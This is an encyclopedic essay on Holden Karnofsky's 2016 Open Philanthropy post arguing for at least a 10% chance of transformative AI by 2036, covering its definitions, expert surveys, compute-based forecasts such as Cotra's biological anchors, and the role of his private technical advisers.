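# Holden Karnofsky's 2016 post on Open Philanthropy's background views on advanced AI

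## What the post claims and how it defines transformative AI

Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* is a blog post about how soon very powerful AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy, the American foundation he co-founded, published it on 6 May 2016 as it prepared to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" as, roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and argued that there was at least a 10% chance of it arriving within 20 years.

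### The foundation and its two posts

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell, which searches for proven and cost-effective charities, in 2007. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In 2016, Open Philanthropy mainly helped the couple give away their fortune. Its staff later put the giving made on its recommendation that year at over $100 million, excluding gifts to GiveWell's top charities.

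Open Philanthropy held that choosing a cause may well be a funder's most important step, whereas many funders start from a cause they already care about and become analytical only afterwards. It judged causes by three criteria: importance (how many individuals a problem affects, and how deeply), neglectedness (how little attention others give it, especially other large donors) and tractability (how likely a funder is to make real progress). It also liked to fund long shots, an approach it called hits-based giving, because a few enormous successes would make up for many failures. In April 2016 it said it was open to work "more than 90% likely to fail", provided that the expected value (the size of the payoff multiplied by its probability) was high enough.

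Karnofsky first heard the case for worrying about advanced AI in 2007 and doubted it for years. *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) describes his move from sceptic to advocate.

The 6 May post covers the definition of transformative AI, the likelihood of it within 20 years, and whether any other development deserves similar attention. Karnofsky stated at the outset that he would leave the risks of AI, and measures to reduce them, for later. He took them up the same month in a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. In it he argued that the cause met all three of the foundation's criteria, and he distinguished deliberate misuse of powerful AI from accidents with systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. He also listed research areas the foundation hoped to fund, which are not in the 6 May post.

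### Two definitions

Karnofsky's definition came from a question about scale. When the foundation looked at US policy, it had considered reforms worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For some causes, he wanted to ask whether anything in the field could compare with the most significant developments in history, though he expected the answer to be no for most causes. His candidates for those developments were the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Since both fall within the last 10,000 years, and the industrial revolution within the last 300, he thought it a mistake to dismiss a third as unprecedented.

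Karnofsky roughly defines transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than)" the industrial or agricultural revolution. Because this leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it fits any of three descriptions.

- **AI scientists.** These are systems able to do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing some other technology, or set of technologies, that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition. The test concerns ability. Human scientists might still work alongside the machines, and the pair might go faster than either alone; Karnofsky put "unaided" in to mark the distance from the software of 2016.
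- **AI workers.** These are systems able to do the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs, or that earned over half of its wages, unaided and at a cost similar to that of employing people. Jobs and wages can come apart: an AI that did well-paid office work but no farm labour might pass on wages and fail on jobs.
- **AI-centred technology.** Here the AI is itself the technology that drives the transition, where an AI scientist would only have invented it. Karnofsky's examples are surveillance and autonomous weapons.

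He granted that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything meeting the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. The detailed definition also improves on the rough one less than it seems to. Its descriptions of AI scientists and AI-centred technology both refer to a transition comparable to the two revolutions, so anyone applying them still has to make the historical judgement that the detailed definition was meant to make precise, and may have to wait decades to make it. Only the description of AI workers offers a test that an economist could apply at the time. Its baseline is the jobs of 2016, which stays the same as people find new kinds of work.

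### Why the term is looser than its neighbours

Three other terms were in use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) meant a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human can. High-level machine intelligence, a term from expert surveys, meant AI that could do the work of most human professions at least as well as an ordinary person.

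Unlike transformative AI, all of these require breadth. A system that met any of them would very probably pass the test for AI workers. In a footnote on Open Philanthropy's site, Karnofsky allowed one exception, a machine that could do the work but cost more than the people it replaced. He thought this minor because computing tends to get cheaper quickly. A system can, however, be transformative without being an AGI. If an AI system could read the scientific literature, generate hypotheses and design experiments to test them, and technology then advanced as sharply as it did in the industrial revolution, the system would be transformative even if it could not teach a class or run a shop.

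Because the definition is loose, several different routes could lead to transformative AI, and some might require only a few of the human brain's abilities. The chance that at least one route succeeds within 20 years would then be higher than the chance for any single route. Karnofsky said the number of possible paths was important to his views on timing.

### What later writers did with it

The term caught on, and its meaning drifted. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) welcomed its focus on effects on society rather than resemblance to humans, but complained that nobody had made clear what "comparable to the industrial revolution" would involve. They proposed three levels, the first being "narrowly transformative" AI, which would irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. "Transformative" AI would have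 a reach like that of electricity or the internal combustion engine. "Radically transformative" AI, which matches Karnofsky's sense, would bring change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. They also pointed out that historians do not agree on any single technology that caused change of that size by itself, and that clusters of technologies seem to have caused it together. Karnofsky's detailed definition allows for this, since the AI scientists it describes may develop a whole set of technologies that drives the transition.

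In her *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, turned the comparison with the industrial revolution into a growth rate that she could use in a quantitative model. The world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and by about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold acceleration if people used it everywhere it was profitable. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, so the threshold is 20–30% a year. An economy doubles in about 23 years at 3% growth and in less than four years at 20%.

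This standard is stricter than the 2016 one. A lasting AI-run surveillance state might well count as transformative under Karnofsky's definition without adding to growth. Cotra's version is more lenient in one respect, because it concerns what the software would do if widely used, so slow adoption or restrictive laws would not disqualify it. *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines* (2020) includes an objection to using growth as the measure: the point of no return, which is what matters for planning, could easily come several years before growth reaches that rate. The research group Epoch AI, in a 2022 summary of Cotra's report, suspected that a somewhat different definition would not have changed her method.

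Growiec and Prettner (2025) raise the bar further in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They quote Karnofsky's rough definition, but they use "transformative AI" to mean machines that perform every economically valuable task better than humans. They place the bar "somewhat higher" than the one for AGI, whereas Karnofsky had placed it lower. Karnofsky later reworded the idea himself in *Forecasting transformative AI*, where he wrote of AI powerful enough to bring about a "qualitatively different future" and concentrated on systems that could automate science and technology. The 2016 forecast should be checked against the detailed 2016 definition, because Karnofsky used that one when he made predictions. Cotra's definition, or Growiec and Prettner's, would make the forecast a much bolder claim than the one he made.

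### At least 10%, at least 1%

Karnofsky thought the only defensible position on timing was "one of very high uncertainty", and he had seen no data or argument that justified confidence. He still asserted a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within 20 years (by 2036). By this he meant that he believed the probability was at least 10%, and was fairly, though not highly, confident that a maximally thorough investigation would produce a figure at least that high. He was highly confident that it would produce a figure of at least 1%.

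Both numbers are lower bounds, so someone who put the probability at 11% or at 40% could fully agree with the statement. Karnofsky was also not predicting that transformative AI would exist by 2036. In the companion post, he called it "quite plausibly more than 100 years away".

The mention of an investigation makes this a claim about how well a probability would hold up under further study, as well as a claim about AI. A 50% estimate for a fair coin is robust because no amount of study will change it, while a 50% estimate for a match between two unfamiliar teams could become 80% after ten minutes with the league table. Karnofsky placed his own estimate between these extremes. He thought more work might conceivably lower it below 10%, but he could hardly imagine it falling below 1%.

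This part of the claim cannot be checked directly, because nobody has carried out a maximally thorough investigation. Karnofsky relied instead on the judgement of a few technical advisers, whom he treated as the nearest available thing to maximally informed people.

### The charge of Pascal's mugging

A forecast of this kind invites the well-known objection that it is a case of "Pascal's mugging", in which a tiny and unfounded probability of huge stakes drives a decision. Expected value is probability multiplied by stakes, so large enough stakes can outweigh any improbability. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, and a chance a thousand times smaller has the same expected value if the stakes are a thousand times larger. The objection arises here because the stakes are the future of civilisation, which are about as large as anyone can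 name.

Karnofsky had used the objection himself. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* he recalled that most supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early organisation concerned with AI risk, had seemed to him to argue that even an infinitesimal chance of success would make MIRI the best charity. For some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them, although the phrase came from MIRI, which consistently opposed such arguments.

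In 2016 Karnofsky still held that "I can't prove that the probability is very low" is no reason to call a probability reasonably high. He defended his own figure by saying that it came from an investigation that could have led him to a much lower one, had his advisers found a larger and more varied set of unsolved problems in AI or given lower odds themselves. Expert surveys that pointed to much later dates, or trends that put computers several decades short of the brain's estimated processing power, could also have lowered his figure, to a lesser degree. He expected new information or further work to take at least another 6 to 12 months to bring his estimate under 10%.

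He added that 10% is within the range where he felt able to distinguish one probability from another. For comparison, he gave two other developments a 5% or lower chance each over the same 20 years. One was that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat for real customers, and the other was that a broad-spectrum cancer drug as effective as Gleevec (a pill that transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia) would come to market. A footnote excludes cases in which AI is a primary driver of the advance, which is necessary because transformative AI might deliver both. He could name several difficult steps for cultured meat, some of which would involve slow experiments and regulatory delays, but he knew of no clear equivalent for AI.

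This is a good reply to the charge in its pure form, since 10% is not a tiny probability and people insure themselves against much less likely events. But the examples show only that Karnofsky was willing to give other things low probabilities. That is some evidence that he distinguished between cases, but not that his figure for AI was right. He also slipped towards the reasoning he rejected when he wrote that an estimate below 10% "would have no solid justification I can identify at this time". The lack of a good argument for a low number does not support a high one. If anything supports the high number, it is the evidence that could have come out differently, and the most important part of that evidence came from private conversations. Karnofsky conceded that he could not realistically aim to be highly convincing to outsiders.

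The 10% is only the probability that transformative AI arrives. For a grant to avert a catastrophe, the AI must also be on course to go badly wrong, and the money must make the difference. If those chances were, purely for illustration, 5% and one in a thousand, the combined probability would be one in 200,000, and a critic could bring the charge again. Such long odds for a single grant don't necessarily defeat the case, but defending the timeline isn't enough to settle it.

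### What the claim was for

Karnofsky also asked whether anything else might transform the world as much and as soon as AI. His candidates included a much greater ability to modify the human body and brain, very cheap and clean energy, radically better manufacturing, a social science powerful enough to redesign how people live, pandemics and extreme climate change, and upheavals in geopolitics or cultural values. He thought few of these were much more likely than transformative AI within 20 years. The major exception was pandemics, which the foundation already worked on, and he allowed that shifts in politics or values might qualify too, depending on what counts as dramatic. AI stood out to him because the field was moving fast, a small number of further breakthroughs could plausibly be enough, and nobody could point to a clear obstacle. He also thought rapid progress in AI might speed up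 almost everything else on the list.

Karnofsky had put a fair amount of time into AI timelines over the previous year, with specialist help, but his survey of the rivals he compared with AI rested on informal conversations, some general reading and a contest on the question-and-answer site Quora. He admitted that he had not investigated many of the rivals to his satisfaction.

Karnofsky wrote in the companion post that AI would still have been a focus area, but with a lower priority, had he thought the chance of transformative AI within 20 years negligible. He considered a 20-year horizon urgent for a philanthropist because new fields and institutions take so long to grow. The shorter horizon also weakened his long-standing concern that AI methods would change so much before transformative AI arrived that technical safety work done in 2016 would be irrelevant to it. Under the higher priority,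 AI was to receive a larger commitment of senior staff time, which was scarcer than money at the foundation, than any other cause, though not necessarily more money that year.

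## Public evidence from expert surveys, computing trends and past forecasts

Karnofsky began his case for the 10% figure with public evidence from surveys of experts and trends in computing power. He put it first because he expected readers to want it first, though his advisers' views influenced him much more. He thought his reading of the evidence was fairly solid, but that the evidence alone would not justify his claim. For the details he relied on Luke Muehlhauser, an Open Philanthropy researcher who reviewed the evidence on AI timelines and then the history of AI forecasts.

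### The survey of the most-cited researchers

Muehlhauser (2016) found only one survey of experts useful. In the others, most respondents were not AI scientists, were already enthusiastic about human-level AI, or had attended a particular conference. That survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016), polled four groups, and Muehlhauser trusted the results from one of them, the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. This group received the questionnaire in May 2013, and 29 replied.

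Respondents were asked to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and to give the years by which they thought high-level machine intelligence would exist with 10%, 50% and 90% probability. They could choose any year up to 5000, or "never".

| Probability | Median year | Mean year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2024 | 2034 | 33 years |
| 50% | 2050 | 2072 | 110 years |
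| 90% | 2070 | 2168 | 342 years |

The survey dates support "10% within 20 years". Both the median and the mean date for a 10% chance fall before 2036, and transformative AI, as the looser standard, should be at least as likely by any given date. A straight line between the 10% and 50% dates gives a rough probability by 2036 of about 28% using the medians and 12% using the means.

The mean of 2034 is weak support. With 29 answers and a standard deviation of 33 years, its margin of error is roughly 12 years either way, so a slightly different set of respondents could easily have pushed it past 2036. The median is more reliable because a single answer of "4000" hardly moves it. Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of the averages, which makes the dates look earlier than they should, but this matters little for the 10% question because only two of the 170 respondents across all four groups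 chose "never", compared with 28 for the 90% question.

The 71 researchers who did not reply are a bigger worry. Müller and Bostrom pressed 17 of them again and got two answers. Both gave earlier dates than the average, but two answers are far too few to show whether the non-respondents held different views. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, was invited as part of another group. He refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom said they wanted to gauge opinion, and did not offer the results as well-founded predictions.

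Karnofsky's main complaint was that respondents gave off-the-cuff answers, with little or no attempt to break the question into parts they could investigate. That makes the answers unreliable but doesn't bias them toward earlier or later dates. His other reservations were about possible biases. People who answer such questions may be unusually enthusiastic about the technology, which would make their dates too early. They may also have been extrapolating from decades of modest funding just as funding was rising sharply (Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million, and OpenAI's backers had committed $1 billion), which would make their dates too late.

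Researchers who know little about neighbouring fields could forecast dates that are too early or too late. They might be too hopeful about a field that turns out to be slow, or might not realise that someone else's methods could solve a problem that looks hopeless to them. Averaging the forecasts adds a bias towards late dates if a few very general methods turn out to be enough, because the people working on those methods get no extra weight. Karnofsky did not estimate the net effect, but he thought the problems in both directions were serious enough to undermine reliance on the surveys.

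Muehlhauser also suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems reckless and anything later seems overconfident. From a chart of past predictions, he estimated by eye that the median forecast had moved later by about one year per calendar year. If respondents choose their dates this way, the survey results would have been much the same whatever the state of AI. He still gave the experts' views some weight, because they could have agreed that human-level AI was at least a century away but did not.

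### When computers match the brain

The other public method is to estimate how much computing the human brain does, then project falling hardware prices forward to the year when that much computing becomes affordable. Grace (2015) worked through several versions in *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware*. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's processing power at about 3 × 10¹³ operations per second, which cost about $3 an hour to rent in 2015. Three estimates for emulating a brain in increasing detail were 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second, which would have cost $100,000, $1 billion and $1 trillion an hour.

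Grace assumed that prices fall tenfold every four years. For the cheapest emulation to compete with a person earning $100 an hour, its price must fall a thousandfold, which would take 12 years, until 2027. The most expensive needs a ten-billion-fold fall, which would take 40 years, until 2055. The date for the middle one is 2043. On Moravec's figure, computers had already passed the mark in about 2009. This half-century of disagreement comes almost entirely from uncertainty about the brain. *Costs of human-level hardware*, by AI Impacts, gives a range of 10^13.5 to 10^25 operations per second, which amounts to 46 years at four years per factor of ten.

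Muehlhauser gave this method very little weight, partly because of the uncertainty about the brain. Better algorithms can also make up for weaker hardware, and most AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He noted that computers had probably matched the computing power of a honeybee's brain for some time, yet nobody could build a small robot that looked after itself outdoors as a bee does. The hardware estimates also do not independently confirm the survey, since many respondents had probably already seen Moravec's projections or similar ones by the futurist Ray Kurzweil.

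The remaining evidence was weak and supported a very wide range of dates. Muehlhauser's own 70% interval for high-level machine intelligence was 10 to 120 years, which he called unstable. Karnofsky concluded from the hardware evidence only that computers might already match the brain and had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. That removes one possible reason for a probability below 10% but hardly supports a higher one.

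### False alarms and the burden of argument

A common objection in 2016 was that AI researchers had promised human-level machines before and been badly wrong. For *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016), Muehlhauser checked the original sources to see how often this had happened. He places the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that by 1978 machines would be designing better machines and taking over the hardest problems in science.

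Some of the famous examples are weaker than their reputation suggests. *Life* magazine reported in 1970 that Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying this, and the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". In a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, only 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, and 42% thought they would take more than 50.

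After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured specialists' knowledge of one narrow task. Researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against overselling these systems. Karnofsky concluded that there had been at least one period of serious over-optimism, and admitted a substantial chance that his foundation would have believed the forecasts of the time. But he saw little sign that this was happening again, and thought the record gave little reason to discount researchers' views more than one already would for their ordinary enthusiasm about their own field.

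Muehlhauser considered whether he would have been fooled. He thought he might well have been if he had studied the question for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly with optimists like Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours of study, he thought he would probably have sided with sceptics such as Claude Shannon. He admitted that he could not read the old arguments without knowing what happened over the next 50 years. Even so, the exercise raises a problem for Karnofsky's case, because it suggests that a person's conclusion can depend on which experts they talk to, and Karnofsky relied most on a few researchers he knew well.

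A related objection is that transformative AI would be so extreme a development that predicting it requires an unusually strong argument. Karnofsky partly agreed, but he again cited the agricultural and industrial revolutions as precedents, and added that each had arguably made another such transition more likely by speeding up innovation and growth.

The agricultural and industrial revolutions show that transitions of this size can happen, but two cases are too few to support a 10% chance of another within 20 years. Two transitions in 10,000 years is one every 5,000 years, which gives a 0.4% chance in any 20-year period. Counting only the last 300 years raises this to about 6%, but we would be choosing that window because it contains a revolution. A 10% chance would require a transition roughly every 190 years. Perhaps transitions are coming faster, as Karnofsky suggested, but two events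 have only one gap between them, so we can't tell whether the gaps are shrinking. The base rate also covers transitions of every kind, so the rate for those caused by AI would be lower.

Karnofsky was also inconsistent about small samples. He thought the history of AI included too few false alarms to be strong evidence against his view, yet his reply on the burden of argument used a sample of two.

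His second reply was that expert surveys implied a chance of more than 90% within 200 years. This supports him better than his first reply, because 90% over 200 years works out at about 21% over 20 if the chance is the same every year. But the number comes from the same surveys he had just criticised, and the chance could easily be much lower in the early decades than in later ones. Past forecasts could not settle the question either. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for lessons in forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it hard to learn much, partly because so many were too vague to score.

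### The biological anchors report

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy returned to the comparison with the brain and repaired its most obvious defect. Moravec and Kurzweil had concentrated on the hardware needed to run a brain-like program. Someone must first find the program, and in modern AI that means training, in which a system runs a vast number of times while an algorithm adjusts it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games of Go. Cotra therefore asked when someone would be able to afford to train a transformative system. She explained the method to Daniel Filan, who interviews AI safety researchers for a podcast:

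1. **Estimate the brain's computing power.** In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), her colleague Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations per second were more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and Cotra's central estimate allows each about one signal a second and one to ten operations per signal.
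2. **Convert this into the size of an AI model.** Human designs are often less efficient than evolved ones, so Cotra's median estimate was that a transformative model built in 2020 would have to be ten times larger than the brain.
3. **Estimate the computation needed for training.** Cotra used six "anchors". The cheapest assumes that AI could learn as efficiently as a child does. Running 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years gives about 10²⁴. The most expensive repeats the computation done by the nervous systems of all our ancestors. Three others extrapolate from existing neural networks and range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸. They differ in how long a system must act before it finds out whether it has succeeded, which might be a second for predicting a word and much longer for running a project.
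4. **Find the date.** Cotra weighted the anchors by plausibility, then projected computing prices, budgets and improvements in algorithms until training became affordable.

Cotra's best guess was an 18% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a 50% chance by about 2050. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives these alongside her more cautious and more aggressive estimates, which put the chance by 2036 at 2% and 45%. The 18% is not fully independent support for the 2016 claim. Cotra told Filan that the foundation already suspected the chance by 2036 was at least 10%, and that her work was loosely focused on finding out whether there was a good case for this. She also called the weights on the anchors the most subjective part of the exercise.

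Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, thought the whole method was misconceived. He did not believe the brain or evolution could be used to estimate how much computation engineers would need, and he expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant before 2050. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky replied that he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but found the method useful for setting limits on plausible dates.

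By early 2026, progress had come largely from more computing power and better algorithms, as Cotra's model assumed, but her predicted dates looked less accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces most of the error to one input. Cotra had assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, based mainly on one paper about image recognition, and said she had researched this component least. The later estimate was 200%. Together with smaller errors elsewhere, this meant that effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with 3.6-fold in the model. Over five years, those rates compound to 140,000-fold and 600-fold. When John Crox put the newer numbers into an updated version of the model, the median date for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

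*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), which takes Yudkowsky's side, argues that estimating the computation AGI requires was always the hard part, and that Cotra got it badly wrong. The size of her error also depends on what is being forecast, since her definition required a tenfold acceleration of economic growth, and AGI could well arrive some years before that. With either target, correcting the model raises the estimated chance of arrival by 2036. In August 2022 Cotra put that chance at about 35%, with a median of 2040.

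### An estimate that ignores progress in AI

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a report on "semi-informative priors" in 2021. He asked what chance of AGI someone should assign if they knew when the field began, how much effort and computing had gone into it, and that nobody had succeeded yet, but nothing about what AI systems could do.

A simple version of the calculation treats each year since 1956 as an attempt. Suppose the chance of success in the first year was 1 in *N*. Each failure lowers the chance for the following year, and after *n* failures the probability of success within the next *k* years is *k* / (*N* + *n* + *k* − 1). If *N* is 300, with 64 failures by 2020 and 16 years left until 2036, the probability is 16/379, or about 4%. Davidson also ran versions that count attempts by research effort or computing power. Both were growing quickly, so a large share of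 all attempts up to 2036 would come after 2020, and his central estimate rose to 8%.

The estimate can be criticised for depending on the chance of success in 1956, which nobody can observe. In the simple version, changing *N* to 100 gives 9%, and changing it to 1,000 gives 1.5%. But Davidson meant the figure as a starting point, to be adjusted in light of what AI can do. Read that way, 8% supports Karnofsky's view more than it weakens it. Although it is the only one of these central estimates below 10%, it leaves out the field's recent progress, which was his main reason for optimism about speed.

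### Surveys and forecasts since

Much larger surveys have followed the small one from 2013. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task. A survey a year earlier had put the 50% date at 2060. Drawing a straight line between the newer dates gives about 28% by 2036, the same as the medians from 2013.

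Even this large survey had the problem of off-the-cuff answers. When respondents were asked about machines that could take over every occupation, the 10% date moved to 2037 and the 50% date to 2116. A machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap between the 50% dates has more to do with the questions' wording than with AI. The 2037 date also implies a chance slightly below 10% by 2036, though for a much more demanding standard than transformative AI.

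Researchers' shorter-range forecasts have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* shows that they expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They also expected it to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020, but it had not done so when the magazine checked.

Specialist forecasters now mostly expect AGI sooner than the surveyed researchers did. In February 2026, Astral Codex Ten described current opinion as ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates held mainly by people who think present methods will fail. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the automation of AI research, reported in mid-2026 that its timelines had shortened slightly. Even someone whose median estimate is the mid-2040s would normally put the chance of AGI by 2036 well above 10%.

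## Private evidence from technical advisers and the progress of deep learning

The evidence that most influenced Karnofsky was a judgement about how AI research was likely to advance, which he reached with a handful of researchers he knew well. It was based partly on published results and partly on a private document.

### Many specialised insights or a few general methods

Karnofsky distinguished "intellectual functions", such as studying physics or writing a memo, from "underlying algorithms", the operations on raw data that produce them. He wanted to know how many different algorithms an AI would need to perform the full range of functions.

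Many of the people Karnofsky spoke to seemed to assume that AI would advance through a very large number of specialised insights, with few or no breakthroughs that helped on many fronts at once. On this view, building an AI scientist would take a series of research projects, since a program that reads papers might have little in common with one that picks good questions, designs experiments or handles equipment. Others expected a few general methods to bring rapid progress in almost every area. They also tended to think that the brain reuses a small set of algorithms, with minor changes, for activities that look unrelated.

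Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with both views and with positions in between. He conceded that much of AI's past progress had come from specialised approaches but thought the latest results favoured general methods. This matters for timing because a forecaster who expects hundreds of separate breakthroughs has to allow time for all of them, while a few general methods could plausibly arrive within 20 years.

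### What deep learning had achieved by 2016

The case for general methods rested on deep learning, which fits many-layered neural networks to data. A network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and transforms it through a series of layers, each with adjustable weights. Training changes the weights until the outputs match known answers. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) compares this to linear regression, but with the ability to capture far more complicated relationships. Because nobody has to write rules for what a dog looks like, nearly the same procedure can learn from speech or games.

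Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI at the foundation, listed recent advances. He relied on the technical advisers' sense of what had impressed academic researchers, so he left out self-driving cars and IBM Watson's victory on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

The clearest example was ImageNet, a contest in which programs label photographs. A program makes a "top-5 error" when the right label is not among its five best guesses. The best team's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. The 2012 breakthrough with deep networks cut the rate by 9.4 percentage points, about three times the usual yearly improvement. According to a footnote on Open Philanthropy's site, these programs did badly on images very unlike the contest's photographs, so they had not matched people at recognising images in general.

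Speech recognition improved similarly. In 2011, the error rate on a standard set of recordings called Switchboard was about 24% with older statistical models and about 16% with deep networks. By 2015 it had fallen to about 8%. Late that year, Deep Speech 2 beat trained humans on three of four transcription tasks.

DeepMind's AlphaGo won eight of ten games of Go against a professional in October 2015, and four of five against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Karnofsky thought it debatable whether this was a surprise, given how much money and hardware had gone into AlphaGo. Another system reached roughly human level on many Atari video games without game-specific tuning. That looks like the best evidence of generality on the list, but the network had to be trained from scratch for each game. According to the footnotes, a single trained network that could play them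 all would have been "an extremely impressive result".

These results show that one method could replace specialised programs in several fields. They are weaker evidence of how far the method would extend, because images, speech and games all supply a correct answer or a score to learn from. A list of successes also leaves out the tasks on which deep learning had failed. Karnofsky did note that newer applications, such as describing pictures and translating phrases, had rarely reached human level, and that researchers had struggled to combine neural networks with logical reasoning.

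Karnofsky's central conjecture was that further work on deep learning, perhaps with one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, had a "live possibility" of producing better-than-human performance in enough fields to be transformative. He did not derive the range of one to three from anything. He thought the conjecture's plausibility depended on what people who understood deep learning's weaknesses would conclude after long discussion, so he turned to his advisers.

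### The core open problems

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah worked at Google Brain, a research group, and Jacob Steinhardt was a doctoral student at Stanford. Karnofsky was close friends with all three, having met them through GiveWell and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Amodei and Steinhardt had joined him in a strategy discussion with MIRI in 2013.

By May 2016 the three advisers had spent several months on a document about "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that seemed important and that humans could do but researchers had not yet reproduced. The advisers also discussed research that might solve these problems. To widen the group, the foundation met with three more early-career researchers from leading universities and companies, and all six continued revising the document.

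Karnofsky concluded from this work that the list of problems was not clearly long, and that many of them might have overlapping solutions or yield to further improvements in deep learning. He saw none that would clearly require many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error or new discoveries about the brain. He thought unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabelled data, might prove very hard and slow the field dramatically, but he saw no reason to be confident that it would. He also concluded that the six researchers' own estimates, taken together, pointed to at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

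Most of these conclusions are that the group had not found an obstacle, and Karnofsky admitted that there might be many core problems they had not thought of. A short list of problems is also compatible with a 3% or 30% chance. The 10% figure rests on the researchers' own estimates, so the claim depends heavily on how well six people could estimate the probability of an unprecedented event.

Karnofsky hoped the researchers would publish the document but left the choice to them, and they appear never to have done so. He did not mention it when he reviewed the foundation's AI work in *Our Progress in 2016 and Plans for 2017* or *Our Progress in 2017 and Plans for 2018*, and nothing like it is in Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which the three advisers and others released in June 2016, is a separate paper about preventing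 accidents.

The closest public substitute for this private evidence is the record of the 2015 conversations, held about a year before the post. The advisers said that researchers understood supervised learning (learning from labelled examples) fairly well and almost everything else poorly. They also said that the type of network behind the advances in image recognition was more than 20 years old. Researchers had since made the networks much larger and run them on far more powerful hardware. Open Philanthropy's notes give no probabilities or dates for transformative AI.

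### How far to trust the advisers

Karnofsky himself raised most of the obvious objections to relying on his advisers, who were relatively junior, were his friends, and did not represent the field. But he had been able to have very long, detailed discussions with them, whereas survey respondents mostly answered without preparation. He had also found that his own intuitions lagged behind theirs. For example, creativity had seemed mysterious to him, but he came to understand that it is not a major obstacle once a system has a good model of the problem and a way to evaluate solutions.

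Friendship was probably a smaller problem than self-selection. Karnofsky described the work as time-consuming, highly speculative and unlikely to advance anyone's career. A researcher who thought transformative AI was a century away would have had little reason to spend months on it, so the six people who agreed to take part were likely to find short timelines plausible already. The private evidence also overlapped with the public evidence. Dewey had chosen his examples with the advisers' help, and the Deep Speech 2 result came from a paper with Amodei as lead author.

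Karnofsky acknowledged that readers could check only some of his evidence. Anyone could repeat his review of surveys and computing trends. He expected experts to accept that deep learning had made major advances, though not necessarily to agree on how major, and to accept that a few general methods might be enough. But he did not expect outsiders to come to share his views on the core open problems unless they became experts or built their own relationships of trust with experts. Even with a published list of the problems, they could not have judged whether the researchers had chosen the right ones.

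In the companion post, Karnofsky worried that the foundation was in an "echo chamber", with its advisers and the effective altruism community reinforcing its views. As a check, the staff approached AI researchers they did not know well, and especially tried to find critics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time of the post, about three-quarters of them with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. That September, Karnofsky called the effective altruism community the closest thing the foundation had to a natural "peer group".

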